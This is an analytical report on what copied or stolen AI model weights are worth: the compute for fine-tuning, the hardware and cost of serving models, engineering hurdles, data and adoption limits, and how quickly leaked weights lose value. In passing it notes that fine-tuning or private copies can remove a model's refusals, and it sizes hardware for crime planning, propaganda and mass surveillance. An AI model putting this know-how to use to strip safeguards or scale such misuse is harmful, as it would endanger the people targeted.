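Covenant-72B gives an idea of how much computation fine-tuning takes. Its developers pre-trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion, or about 1.3% as many. Both stages updated all the weights, so fine-tuning also took about 1.3% as many operations. If the same share applied to Mistral Large 4, fine-tuning would take roughly 75,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 400 GPUs. Mistral used ten times as many GPUs for about eight times as long. The real figure could be much higher, because the Covenant team taught its model only to hold conversations and follow instructions.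 Reinforcement learning on difficult problems takes longer, and developers can continue it for as long as the model improves. Methods that change only a small part of the weights would take less computation.

The fine-tuned Covenant model scored 26.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 10.7% for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B, and it also followed instructions better. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test was 67.1% before fine-tuning and 67.4% after, although the two tests used slightly different formats. This fits a common view among developers that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use particular software, work in a specialised field or stop refusing requests, but it is a poor way to add the broad knowledge that comes from training on trillions of tokens of text.

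A fine-tuned model is therefore usually about as far behind the frontier in general ability as its base model. If the base is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap is small. In a narrow field, the fine-tuned version could match or beat a better general model, particularly if its developer has data that others lack. Fine-tuning is the cheapest and most dependable way to get a strong model without a large cluster, and many organisations can afford it. But it depends on companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek continuing to release their weights. If they stopped, fine-tuners would still have the old models, but they would fall further behind the frontier.

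### Reasoning models and the size of the cluster

Since 2024, developers have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, mainly to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This changes the hardware that training requires. For each problem, the model writes many attempts, and a program scores them. Writing the attempts is inference, so the machines that do it don't have to exchange updates several times a second. They send back text and occasionally receive new weights, and they can keep working with weights that are a few updates old.

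In 2025, the American company Prime Intellect showed that reinforcement learning can be done over the internet. Its INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 nodes to continue training QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated the model's attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those that updated its weights. About four-fifths of the work could therefore run on scattered machines. This is harder with the largest models because sending each new version takes hours, unless the developer sends only the changes. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for its larger successor project, INTELLECT-3.

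Reinforcement learning also needs a capable starting model, since a model that never solves a problem produces no successful attempts to learn from. Pre-training still favours a large, tightly connected cluster, and the work that is easiest to spread out comes after it. Reasoning models write long answers, so each attempt takes more computing than a short reply. A developer that wants to lead in reasoning may therefore need more chips in total than before, even if fewer of them have to be in the same building.

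Longer reasoning at inference also lets the holder of a model get better answers without further training. Someone with a few servers and a single important problem can let an open-weight model work on it for days. This weakens policies that cover only training, and Barnett suggests that governments may have to monitor inference as well. He also points out that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and those are the easiest for governments to find.

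Barnett worries more about a model that can do AI research. Its holder could look for more efficient training methods using inference alone, and each improvement would reduce the number of chips needed to train the next model. The holder would still have to test the ideas in training runs, but early tests can be small. A few thousand chips might then be enough to begin narrowing a gap that today takes a far larger cluster to close.

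## How much hardware does it take to run a copied model?

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a single server with eight chips can run Mistral Large 4. The minimum number of chips depends on how much memory the machine has and how fast its processors can read it.

### Memory for one copy

A machine has to hold all the weights, plus some working memory for each conversation:

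memory needed = weights × bytes per weight + conversations × working memory per conversation

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, they take up 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 gigabytes for conversations.

The actual memory margin is smaller. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, lists the 8-bit file at 1.1 terabytes in its guide *Mistral Large 4* and recommends 1.2 terabytes of memory. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) likewise specifies an eight-GPU server with more than a terabyte of memory. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with about 180 gigabytes each, would leave more room.

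The working memory, called the KV cache, holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a token. Its size depends on the model's design. For the older Mistral Large 3, the hardware calculator in ApX's *Mistral Large 3* estimates 352 kilobytes per token, or about 2.9 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). DeepSeek's V3 compresses the cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 0.6 gigabytes for the same conversation. If Large 4 falls between the two, 78 gigabytes would be enough for 27 to 135 such conversations.

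Long conversations use a lot of memory. Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens at once, and a single conversation of that length would take at least 70 gigabytes. vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a guide to running a smaller Mistral model, notes that the model's 134 gigabytes of weights fit on one B200 but leave little room for long conversations, and recommends eight H200s instead.

### The speed of one conversation

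A model handles a request in two phases, as Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* explains. It first reads the whole input and can process many of its tokens at once. Then it writes the answer one token at a time.

Processor speed usually limits the reading phase. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight used, or about 98 billion operations for Large 4. Eight H200s can together perform at most nearly 16 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. If they sustain 40% of that, they can read about 65,000 tokens a second.

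Memory limits the writing phase. For every new token, the processors have to fetch the weights they need from memory, so the speed of one conversation can't exceed this bound:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Large 4 uses only some of its weights for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate subnetworks called experts. According to news.at, it uses 4 of 128 experts selected at each step, plus one that is always active. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts the number of active weights at 49 billion per token, or 52 billion including the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. The machine must still hold all 1.05 trillion weights, because the next token may use different experts.

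An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory, so eight can read 38.4. Each token requires reading 49 gigabytes, so the eight chips can generate at most about 780 tokens per second. Real servers are much slower, partly because the chips have to exchange results many times for each token.

Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face team ran Large 4 at about 15 tokens per second on an Apple desktop computer with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes of memory. Only a version compressed to about 2 or 3 bits per weight would have fitted. Apple gives the machine's memory bandwidth as 819 gigabytes per second, which limits such a version to between 35 and 57 tokens per second. The test reached roughly a third of that limit, which is still faster than most people read.

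### Why a server should have many users

One conversation leaves most of a server's computing power idle, because the processors spend their time waiting for weights. If several users' requests run together, the processors can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. The limit on total output then becomes:

total tokens per second = conversations × memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights read + bytes of working memory read)

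A mixture-of-experts model gains less from this at first, because different conversations use different experts. If the choices are spread evenly, 64 conversations together use about 87% of the experts at each step, and 256 use practically all of them. The table below gives upper bounds on speed for Large 4 at 8 bits on eight H200s. It leaves out working memory, which would lower the speeds further.

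| Conversations at once | Weights read per step | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 GB | 780 | 780 |
| 8 | 250 GB | 1,240 | 155 |
| 64 | 915 GB | 2,690 | 42 |
| 256 | 1,050 GB | 9,370 | 37 |

Going from one conversation to 64 multiplies total output by only about 3.5. Going from 64 to 256 multiplies it by about 3.5 again and barely slows each conversation, since the server was already reading most of the weights. But 256 conversations of ordinary length don't fit into 78 gigabytes of working memory. Operators therefore compress the weights, buy chips with more memory, or divide the experts among several servers so that each holds fewer weights and has more room for conversations.

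This probably explains why Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, whose 1.56 terabytes of weights would fit on two servers with eight H200s each. The larger number suits a busy service, but someone running the model privately can accept a slower, less efficient setup.

### What one server costs

Nvidia doesn't publish server prices, and sellers usually give each customer a separate quote. In 2025, a server with eight H200s typically cost 300,000 to 400,000 dollars, and specialised cloud companies rented out the chips for roughly 2 to 4 dollars an hour each. Prices may well be higher in late 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, warns that prices fluctuate with availability.

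The estimates here are based on a price of 350,000 dollars to buy an eight-chip server, or 3 dollars per chip-hour to rent one, which is 24 dollars an hour for the whole server. These are 2025 prices, and the costs below rise or fall in proportion to them. At these prices, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 20 months of continuous use, excluding electricity and staff costs.

The cost per token depends mostly on how busy the server is. If one person runs a single conversation at 100 tokens per second, a rented server costs about $67 per million tokens. Mistral's documentation lists a price of $2.10 per million output tokens on its own service. To approach that price, the rented server would have to generate about 3,000 tokens per second around the clock. People who run a private copy are therefore paying extra for privacy, control, and the ability to remove the model's refusals.

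### A thousand agents, or a million

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. It needs more working memory than a short chat does because it keeps a record of what it has done.

A server of eight H200s running Large 4, compressed to 4 bits per weight, has about 518 gigabytes left for working memory. If each agent keeps 50,000 tokens of history at DeepSeek's 70 kilobytes per token, it needs 3.5 gigabytes, so nearly 150 agents would fit. With 100 agents, the bandwidth formula allows about 40 tokens per second each. Half of that is a reasonable guess for a real system, so a cautious estimate is that one server would support 100 agents at 20 tokens per second each. If Large 4 needs as much working memory as ApX estimates for Large 3, only about 30 agents would fit.

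In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures from its own service that serve as a check. Over 24 hours, its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s (a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market). Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service was generating about 93,000 answers at once on average, or roughly 400 per server.

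DeepSeek had several advantages that the cautious estimate doesn't assume. Its model used 37 billion weights per token instead of 49 billion, the average conversation contained only about 5,000 tokens, and its engineers divided the experts among many connected servers. A copier with less experience and longer tasks would probably do worse. The low end of each range in this table assumes 400 agents per server, and the high end assumes 100. The power figures use Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight chips.

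| Agents at once | Servers | Chips | Power before cooling | Cost to buy | Cost to rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3–10 | 24–80 | 0.03–0.1 MW | $1–3.5 million | $0.6–2 million |
| 100,000 | 250–1,000 | 2,000–8,000 | 2.6–10 MW | $90–350 million | $50–210 million |
| 1 million | 2,500–10,000 | 20,000–80,000 | 26–102 MW | $0.9–3.5 billion | $0.5–2.1 billion |

The purchase costs cover only the servers, not buildings, cooling or networks. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, so a server could support more of them than these figures indicate.

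A million agents need a lot of hardware for one organisation, but little compared with what the industry produces. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that the chip company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 have as much computing power as 2 million H100s. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so even 80,000 H200s would have only 4% of those TPUs' computing power.

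Chinese chips also look better by this measure than they do for training. The Huawei Ascend 950DT computes much more slowly than an H200, but it has slightly more memory and only about a sixth less bandwidth. If Huawei's software worked as well as Nvidia's, the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia could run more than 1.5 million agents, even at the cautious rate.

The hardware requirement is also falling. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Running a model on chips newer than the H200 would probably take fewer servers than the table shows.

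Developers can also reduce the hardware requirement by training models to use fewer tokens. Mistral says Large 4 scores about as well as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on a set of programming tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task. If that holds in ordinary use, the same server could finish nearly twice as many tasks, so the number of agents is only a rough measure of how much work gets done.

The servers don't have to be in one place, because each can hold a complete copy of the model and only text has to pass in and out. A server that writes 2,000 tokens per second sends about 8 kilobytes of text per second, which a household internet connection can carry. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors enforcing an arms-control agreement allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but restrict the group's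 connection to the outside. The group could then answer requests but couldn't take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inference is harder to limit because it needs so little bandwidth. An operator could scatter 1,000 servers over hundreds of ordinary buildings, although this would give up some of the efficiency of DeepSeek's connected servers.

### Compressed copies

Storing the weights with fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory and speeds up the writing phase, because the processor reads fewer bytes per token. As the number of bits falls, the output gets worse, slowly at first and then faster.

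| Version of Large 4 | Memory needed, according to Unsloth | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.2 TB | Eight B200s |
| 4-bit | 630 GB | Four B200s |
| 3-bit | 435–500 GB | Desktop computer with 512 GB |
| 2-bit | 310–390 GB | Desktop computer with 512 GB |
| 1-bit | 256–270 GB | Two small Nvidia desktop systems |

Mistral offers a 4-bit version and specifies four B200 or B300 chips for it, half as many for one copy (Lautier, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). The loss in quality at 4 bits is usually small, but vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* reports that the older model's 4-bit version performed worse than its 8-bit version on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens. A long-running agent can easily reach that length.

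There is less evidence for compression below 4 bits. Unsloth says its 2-bit version keeps 95% of the original's "top-1 accuracy" and its 1-bit version 91%. This presumably means that the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's that often. Many mismatches are harmless, since two words can serve equally well. But an agent writes thousands of tokens, and a single wrong one in a program or a calculation can spoil the result. Unsloth ran these tests on its own product, and they don't measure how many long tasks the compressed versions can complete.

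A private buyer could afford the hardware to run the smallest version of a trillion-weight model. Unsloth says that the 233-gigabyte file should fit on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. Xataka reviewed the current machine with that much memory, the M5 Ultra, which cost 16,329 euros. Its bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second would allow about 110 tokens per second in theory, or perhaps 35 if it reaches the same share of the theoretical limit as the older Apple machine did. It would have hardly any memory left for long conversations or additional users.

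### Smaller models on a single graphics card

Large 4 doesn't fit on a gaming computer, even in its most compressed form. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the best gaming cards, has 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, that has room for a model of roughly 40 to 50 billion weights and some working memory. The card's owner needs a model that a developer made small from the start.

Small models improve quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost less than $2,500, matched the performance that the best models of any kind had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Small models can also store fewer facts, which matters more in a field such as chemistry than in a programming task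 where the model can run its code to test it.

Some of these models also run on laptops. In October 2026, LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) ranked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B first among 116 open-weight models for Apple computers. It needs 24 gigabytes of memory and generates 118 tokens per second on Apple's M5 Max chip. It is fast because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Users don't need much expertise either. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies can't see them being used.

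Epoch AI's result applies to different models that have similar test scores to a frontier model and can run on a gaming card within a year. Someone with a training cluster has to make and release them. A stolen frontier model's file stays the same size, so the result doesn't mean that the stolen model itself will run on a gaming card in that time.

### Which uses need a data centre

A single server is enough for anyone who needs a few good answers or a moderate amount of continuous work, such as searching a particular program for security flaws, planning a crime, or helping a small team with research. It is also enough for some tasks that sound much larger, such as writing posts for a propaganda campaign. At 2,000 tokens per second, one server writes about 130 million words a day, enough for 2.6 million social media posts of 50 words each. The number of convincing accounts would limit the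 campaign long before computing power did.

A thousand agents doing AI research would fit on ten servers or fewer, which fill a few racks in an ordinary computer room. But the training runs to test their ideas could easily need more chips than the agents themselves.

Mass surveillance needs more hardware, but most of the work is reading, which models do much faster than writing. Suppose a government wants Large 4 to read 5,000 tokens of messages and write a 500-token assessment each day for every person in a country of 50 million. Reading would take about 45 servers and writing about 145. Together they would draw about 2 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small data centre that outsiders could easily overlook. For a population of 1.4 billion, this would take more than 5,000 servers and over 50 megawatts. Using a smaller model to filter out harmless messages first could considerably reduce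 both the number of servers and the power they draw.

Running very many agents at once does require data centres. A company selling a popular AI service would need them, as would a state automating a large part of its office work. To run a million agents, the operator has to obtain tens of thousands of chips and up to about 100 megawatts of power, whether in one large building or many small ones.

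## What does a copier need besides the file and the chips?

Once an organisation has a model's weights and a server that can hold them, it needs people who can get the model running. If the model is popular and the chips come from Nvidia, they may only have to install free software and follow published instructions. An unusual model or unfamiliar chips can take skilled engineers weeks or months. The organisation may also need data that it can't download, and it has to fit the model into its work before the model is of much use.

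### What a weights file leaves out

A weights file is a list of tensors, or blocks of numbers, each with its dimensions and usually a name. An engineer can work out from these how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts it contains. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short opinion post on AI security, concludes that thieves would learn the architecture and little else. The file doesn't contain the training data, the training methods or the results of failed experiments. It also lacks the serving software and the tools that let a commercial assistant search the web or run programs. Banerjee adds that thieves might still recover some of the developer's methods by questioning the model, if the developer trained it on internal documents.

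Even the file's description of the architecture may be incomplete. Between layers, a model applies a simple formula called an activation function, and the file may not specify which one. Participants in an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, suggested trying the standard formulas and keeping whichever gave the best results. This works less well for parts the developer invented. One participant guessed that reconstructing a model could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many such parts it had. But participants also thought that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal much of the code.

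Developers of open-weight models normally explain how to run them, but operators can still miss details. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026), DeepSeek V4 comes without the usual template that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins, so operators have to format each conversation with rules specific to this model.

### Serving a very large model

In early 2025, DeepSeek published usage figures along with an account of how it served its V3 and R1 models. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces that account. One group of servers processes the users' input and another generates the answers. DeepSeek also spreads the model's experts over many chips to serve more users at once.

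This arrangement adds network traffic, because at every layer each token has to travel to the chips that hold the experts it needs. DeepSeek schedules the work so that the chips compute on some tokens while others are in transit. It also has to balance the load, because otherwise a chip with popular experts would make the others wait. It keeps intermediate results from earlier requests on disk, and on the day it described, the servers reused those results for 56% of input tokens instead of processing them again.

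Each server read about 73,700 tokens per second, including stored ones, or wrote about 14,800. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported that DeepSeek calculated a theoretical profit of 545% of its costs. The real profit was lower because the calculation applied R1's prices to all use, and DeepSeek charged less for V3.

Two months later, an open-source team had built a similar system on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server. The team says this nearly matched DeepSeek, although the two systems used different chips and handled different requests. DeepSeek had helped by releasing much of its own software, including a load balancer and a file system listed in its *open infra index*. A developer that keeps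 such software secret gives imitators much less help.

Small operators can't use all of these methods. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that adding servers to a single serving system raises the output of each server as well as the total. Someone with two servers therefore pays more per token than DeepSeek, even with equally good engineers.

Each new model also needs engineering work to run well. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, engineers spent thousands of hours tuning its performance (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*). Two free serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran it on Nvidia chips from the first day. On AMD's MI355X chips, each user got one or two tokens per second at first. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold within 26 days, mostly by replacing general-purpose code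 with kernels, small programs written for a particular chip.

Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a more dangerous fault. It could handle only layers 4,096 numbers wide, but V4 Pro's are 7,168 wide. At first the program stopped with an error message. Nvidia's engineers then removed the check that produced the message without adding support for the larger size. For more than a week, the program produced invalid text on its default settings without warning, until Shan and colleagues found and fixed the cause.

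### Moving to unfamiliar chips

Huang had a similar problem when adapting the smaller V4-Flash to AMD's older MI250 chips. An early version generated about 60 tokens per second, but part of the calculation returned only zeros. After Huang replaced that part, another was still returning its results in the wrong order. The first correct version generated only about 15 tokens per second. Further tuning and twice as many processors eventually raised the speed to 89.

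Huawei's chips can be harder to work with. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes running two versions of V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve corrections to Huawei's serving software and switch off several features that would have made it faster. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes failed and the service had to restart. One version, which also handles images, eventually matched or exceeded its reference scores on two standard tests, so the chips could run the model correctly. Yu used a single server and made no controlled comparison with Nvidia, so the study doesn't show how much extra time Huawei's chips require.

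Training is harder to move than inference. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, quotes a developer at a Shanghai research institute who expects switching to Huawei's chips to add at least 50% to his team's time and costs. An engineer in Beijing estimated that training an open-source model such as DeepSeek's on Huawei's Ascend chips might take two or three engineers an extra month. A new model such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published without the source code, might take about ten engineers more than six extra months by the same engineer's estimate. That is at least 60 engineer-months instead of two or three. The salaries would still cost far less than a training cluster, and the delay would probably matter more than the salaries.

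According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, DeepSeek tried Huawei's and other Chinese chips while developing a new flagship model. The results weren't good enough, so it moved some of the training to Nvidia chips it had allegedly smuggled in. Two industry sources in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* said DeepSeek had trained its April 2026 model on Nvidia chips, although it had optimised the finished model to run on Huawei's.

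In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and said it had trained and run the model entirely on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan hasn't named the supplier, so outsiders can't tell who made the chips or how much extra work they required. If the claim is accurate, a company with enough engineers can already train a very large model on Chinese hardware, and DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Huawei's chips would be less ambitious than it seems.

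### Data that nobody has published

A copier can run a model without its training data, because training has already built the useful patterns into the weights. The copier does need data to adapt the model or train a successor, but only the data that owners keep private is scarce, including programming tasks with reliable automatic scoring.

The operator of a popular service also sees what people ask and where the answers fail, while someone with a private copy sees only their own requests. Distillation can replace some of the missing examples, but the copier can't learn from it what thousands of other customers want.

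Nobody seems to have measured how much a lack of private data would hold back a developer with enough chips and staff. Chinese developers have come close to the frontier without direct access to American companies' private data, which suggests that lacking it limits general ability only modestly. But if the American accusations of distillation are true, these developers got some of that data indirectly.

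Private data probably matters more in specialised work. A bank that copies a rival's fraud-detection model doesn't get the rival's future transactions, which it would need to keep the model up to date. A hospital can adapt an open-weight model to its own records, which an outsider with the same weights doesn't have.

### Fitting a model into an organisation

Companies that pay for access to a leading model don't need its weights or their own chips, so if they still get little out of it, something else must be holding them back. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40% said their organisation was using agents at scale in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller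 organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

Only 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, while 80% said that it had made them more productive personally. These are people's own judgements, and some may not know how AI affects their company's earnings. About a fifth said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their use of AI.

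Software companies keep better records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They measured how much more developers did at each stage of the work when they used every available kind of tool, from simple code completion to agents that work alone.

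| Measure | Increase with all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 30% |

People still have to review the changes, decide what to build and prepare the software for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. For a single stage in which the two count equally, this gives:

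output = (½ × AI production⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both quantities start at 1 and AI production rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI production would raise output by no more than 26% unless people did more work or the tools took over some of their work. This is only an illustration, because real software passes through several stages and agents already help with some of the later ones.

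The study also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps grew but total use of new apps did not. The researchers couldn't observe most software that companies write for their own use, where agents may have a larger effect. They also couldn't assign the tools at random, although before adopting them, developers had followed the same trends as the comparison group.

These delays matter most to a company or government that wants to change how thousands of people work. A small group that wants one program for its own use has no customers to win and may not care about thorough review.

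### Skill in the laboratory

A model can describe a laboratory procedure, but someone still has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with this. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

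Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

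The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Its records show that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may not have known enough to notice these errors, which could explain why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

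Participants also had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials, so a real project would be harder. But the models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using them. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### Can AI supply the missing expertise?

Those who think copying is easy can reply that a copier no longer needs much expertise, because free programs handle most of the serving and AI agents can write the rest of the code. The claim about free programs is well supported. The open-source team needed only two months to build a system comparable to DeepSeek's, and V4 ran on Nvidia chips from the day of its release. Anyone who downloads the latest version of vLLM gets other people's work for free.

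The evidence about agents is less direct. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. Agents therefore seem to replace some specialist suppliers. But technology companies reported this most often, at 41%, and they already employ many programmers. The figure for healthcare organisations was 39%, which suggests that a company doesn't have to specialise in software to benefit.

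Demirer and colleagues found larger gains in coding activity among developers who had been less active, though these developers weren't necessarily less skilled. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40%. None of these studies tested whether people without experience could use agents to set up a trillion-weight model on many servers.

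Agents are probably better suited to this work than to most other jobs in an organisation, because they can measure how many tokens a server produces, change the code and measure again. They can also compare the server's answers with those of a version known to be correct, which would have exposed the faults in Nvidia's program and Huang's early version. Someone who copies an open-weight model can usually get correct answers from the developer's own service, but a thief with an unreleased model has no such reference unless they also stole the code that runs it. Laboratory work gives much slower feedback, and an agent can't practise handling cells for a novice.

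### Which costs fall for everyone

The cost of serving a popular open-weight model falls for all its users. Shan and colleagues found that better software alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 chips on V4 from about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 in six weeks. Most of these improvements went into free programs. Buyers of Chinese chips also benefit as suppliers correct faults like those Yu found, but a new model with unusual features can bring new faults.

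Someone who steals a closed model benefits less. General improvements to the serving programs still help, but nobody else is writing code for that model's unusual parts. The thief has to write that code in secret, or ask AI agents to write it, and may have to do it again for the next stolen model.

Other requirements don't become easier to meet simply because a technology spreads. Private data stays scarce as long as its owners don't share it, and the operator of a busy service collects more every day. Companies can learn from each other's mistakes, but each still has to reorganise its own work. People who need laboratory skills have to practise them. Better models could shorten that practice, although Hong's trial suggests the models of mid-2025 did so only slightly, if at all.

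## How fast do leaked weights lose their value?

A copied model's relative value is its advantage over the best model that anyone can download for free. This advantage shrinks as developers release better free models, and it disappears once one of them is as good. Some people conclude that a leak or theft does little lasting damage. That depends on whether value means this advantage or the model's absolute capability, which is what its holder can do with it, such as finding a flaw in a program. Absolute capability doesn't shrink as other models improve, and better tools can raise it.

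The leak of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, involved both kinds of value. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them publicly for download. Volunteers soon wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions on ordinary laptops, and a team at Stanford spent less than 600 dollars fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. This work let people do more with the same leaked weights. Their relative value was gone by July at the latest, about four and a half months after the leak, when Meta released the better Llama 2 for download.

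In January 2024 a user posted a compressed model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Less than three months later, Meta released Llama 3, which included a stronger model of the same size. Both leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access. Spies who stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so public leaks are a poor guide to how many secret copies exist.

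A model can also become more useful if its holder spends more on running it. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of research on hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with the same weights and a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Rerunning only the failures exaggerates the gain somewhat, because it gives the model a second chance at them.

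### How soon free models catch up

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

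The gap in ability is wider than a four-month lag suggests. It averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag can be this short and the gap this wide because closed models improve in jumps. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier with 153.5, and by April OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, shows the same pattern on another index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was well ahead of both.

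A thief would presumably take the best closed model available. The question is then how long open-weight developers will need to match that model, which nobody can measure until they have matched it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, calls this the forward-looking gap. Like nearly all other work, it instead measures the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight models have just matched.

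The measured gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train on tasks that resemble the public tests. Part of the private gap may be measurement error, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, whose software can have faults like the one in Nvidia's serving program.

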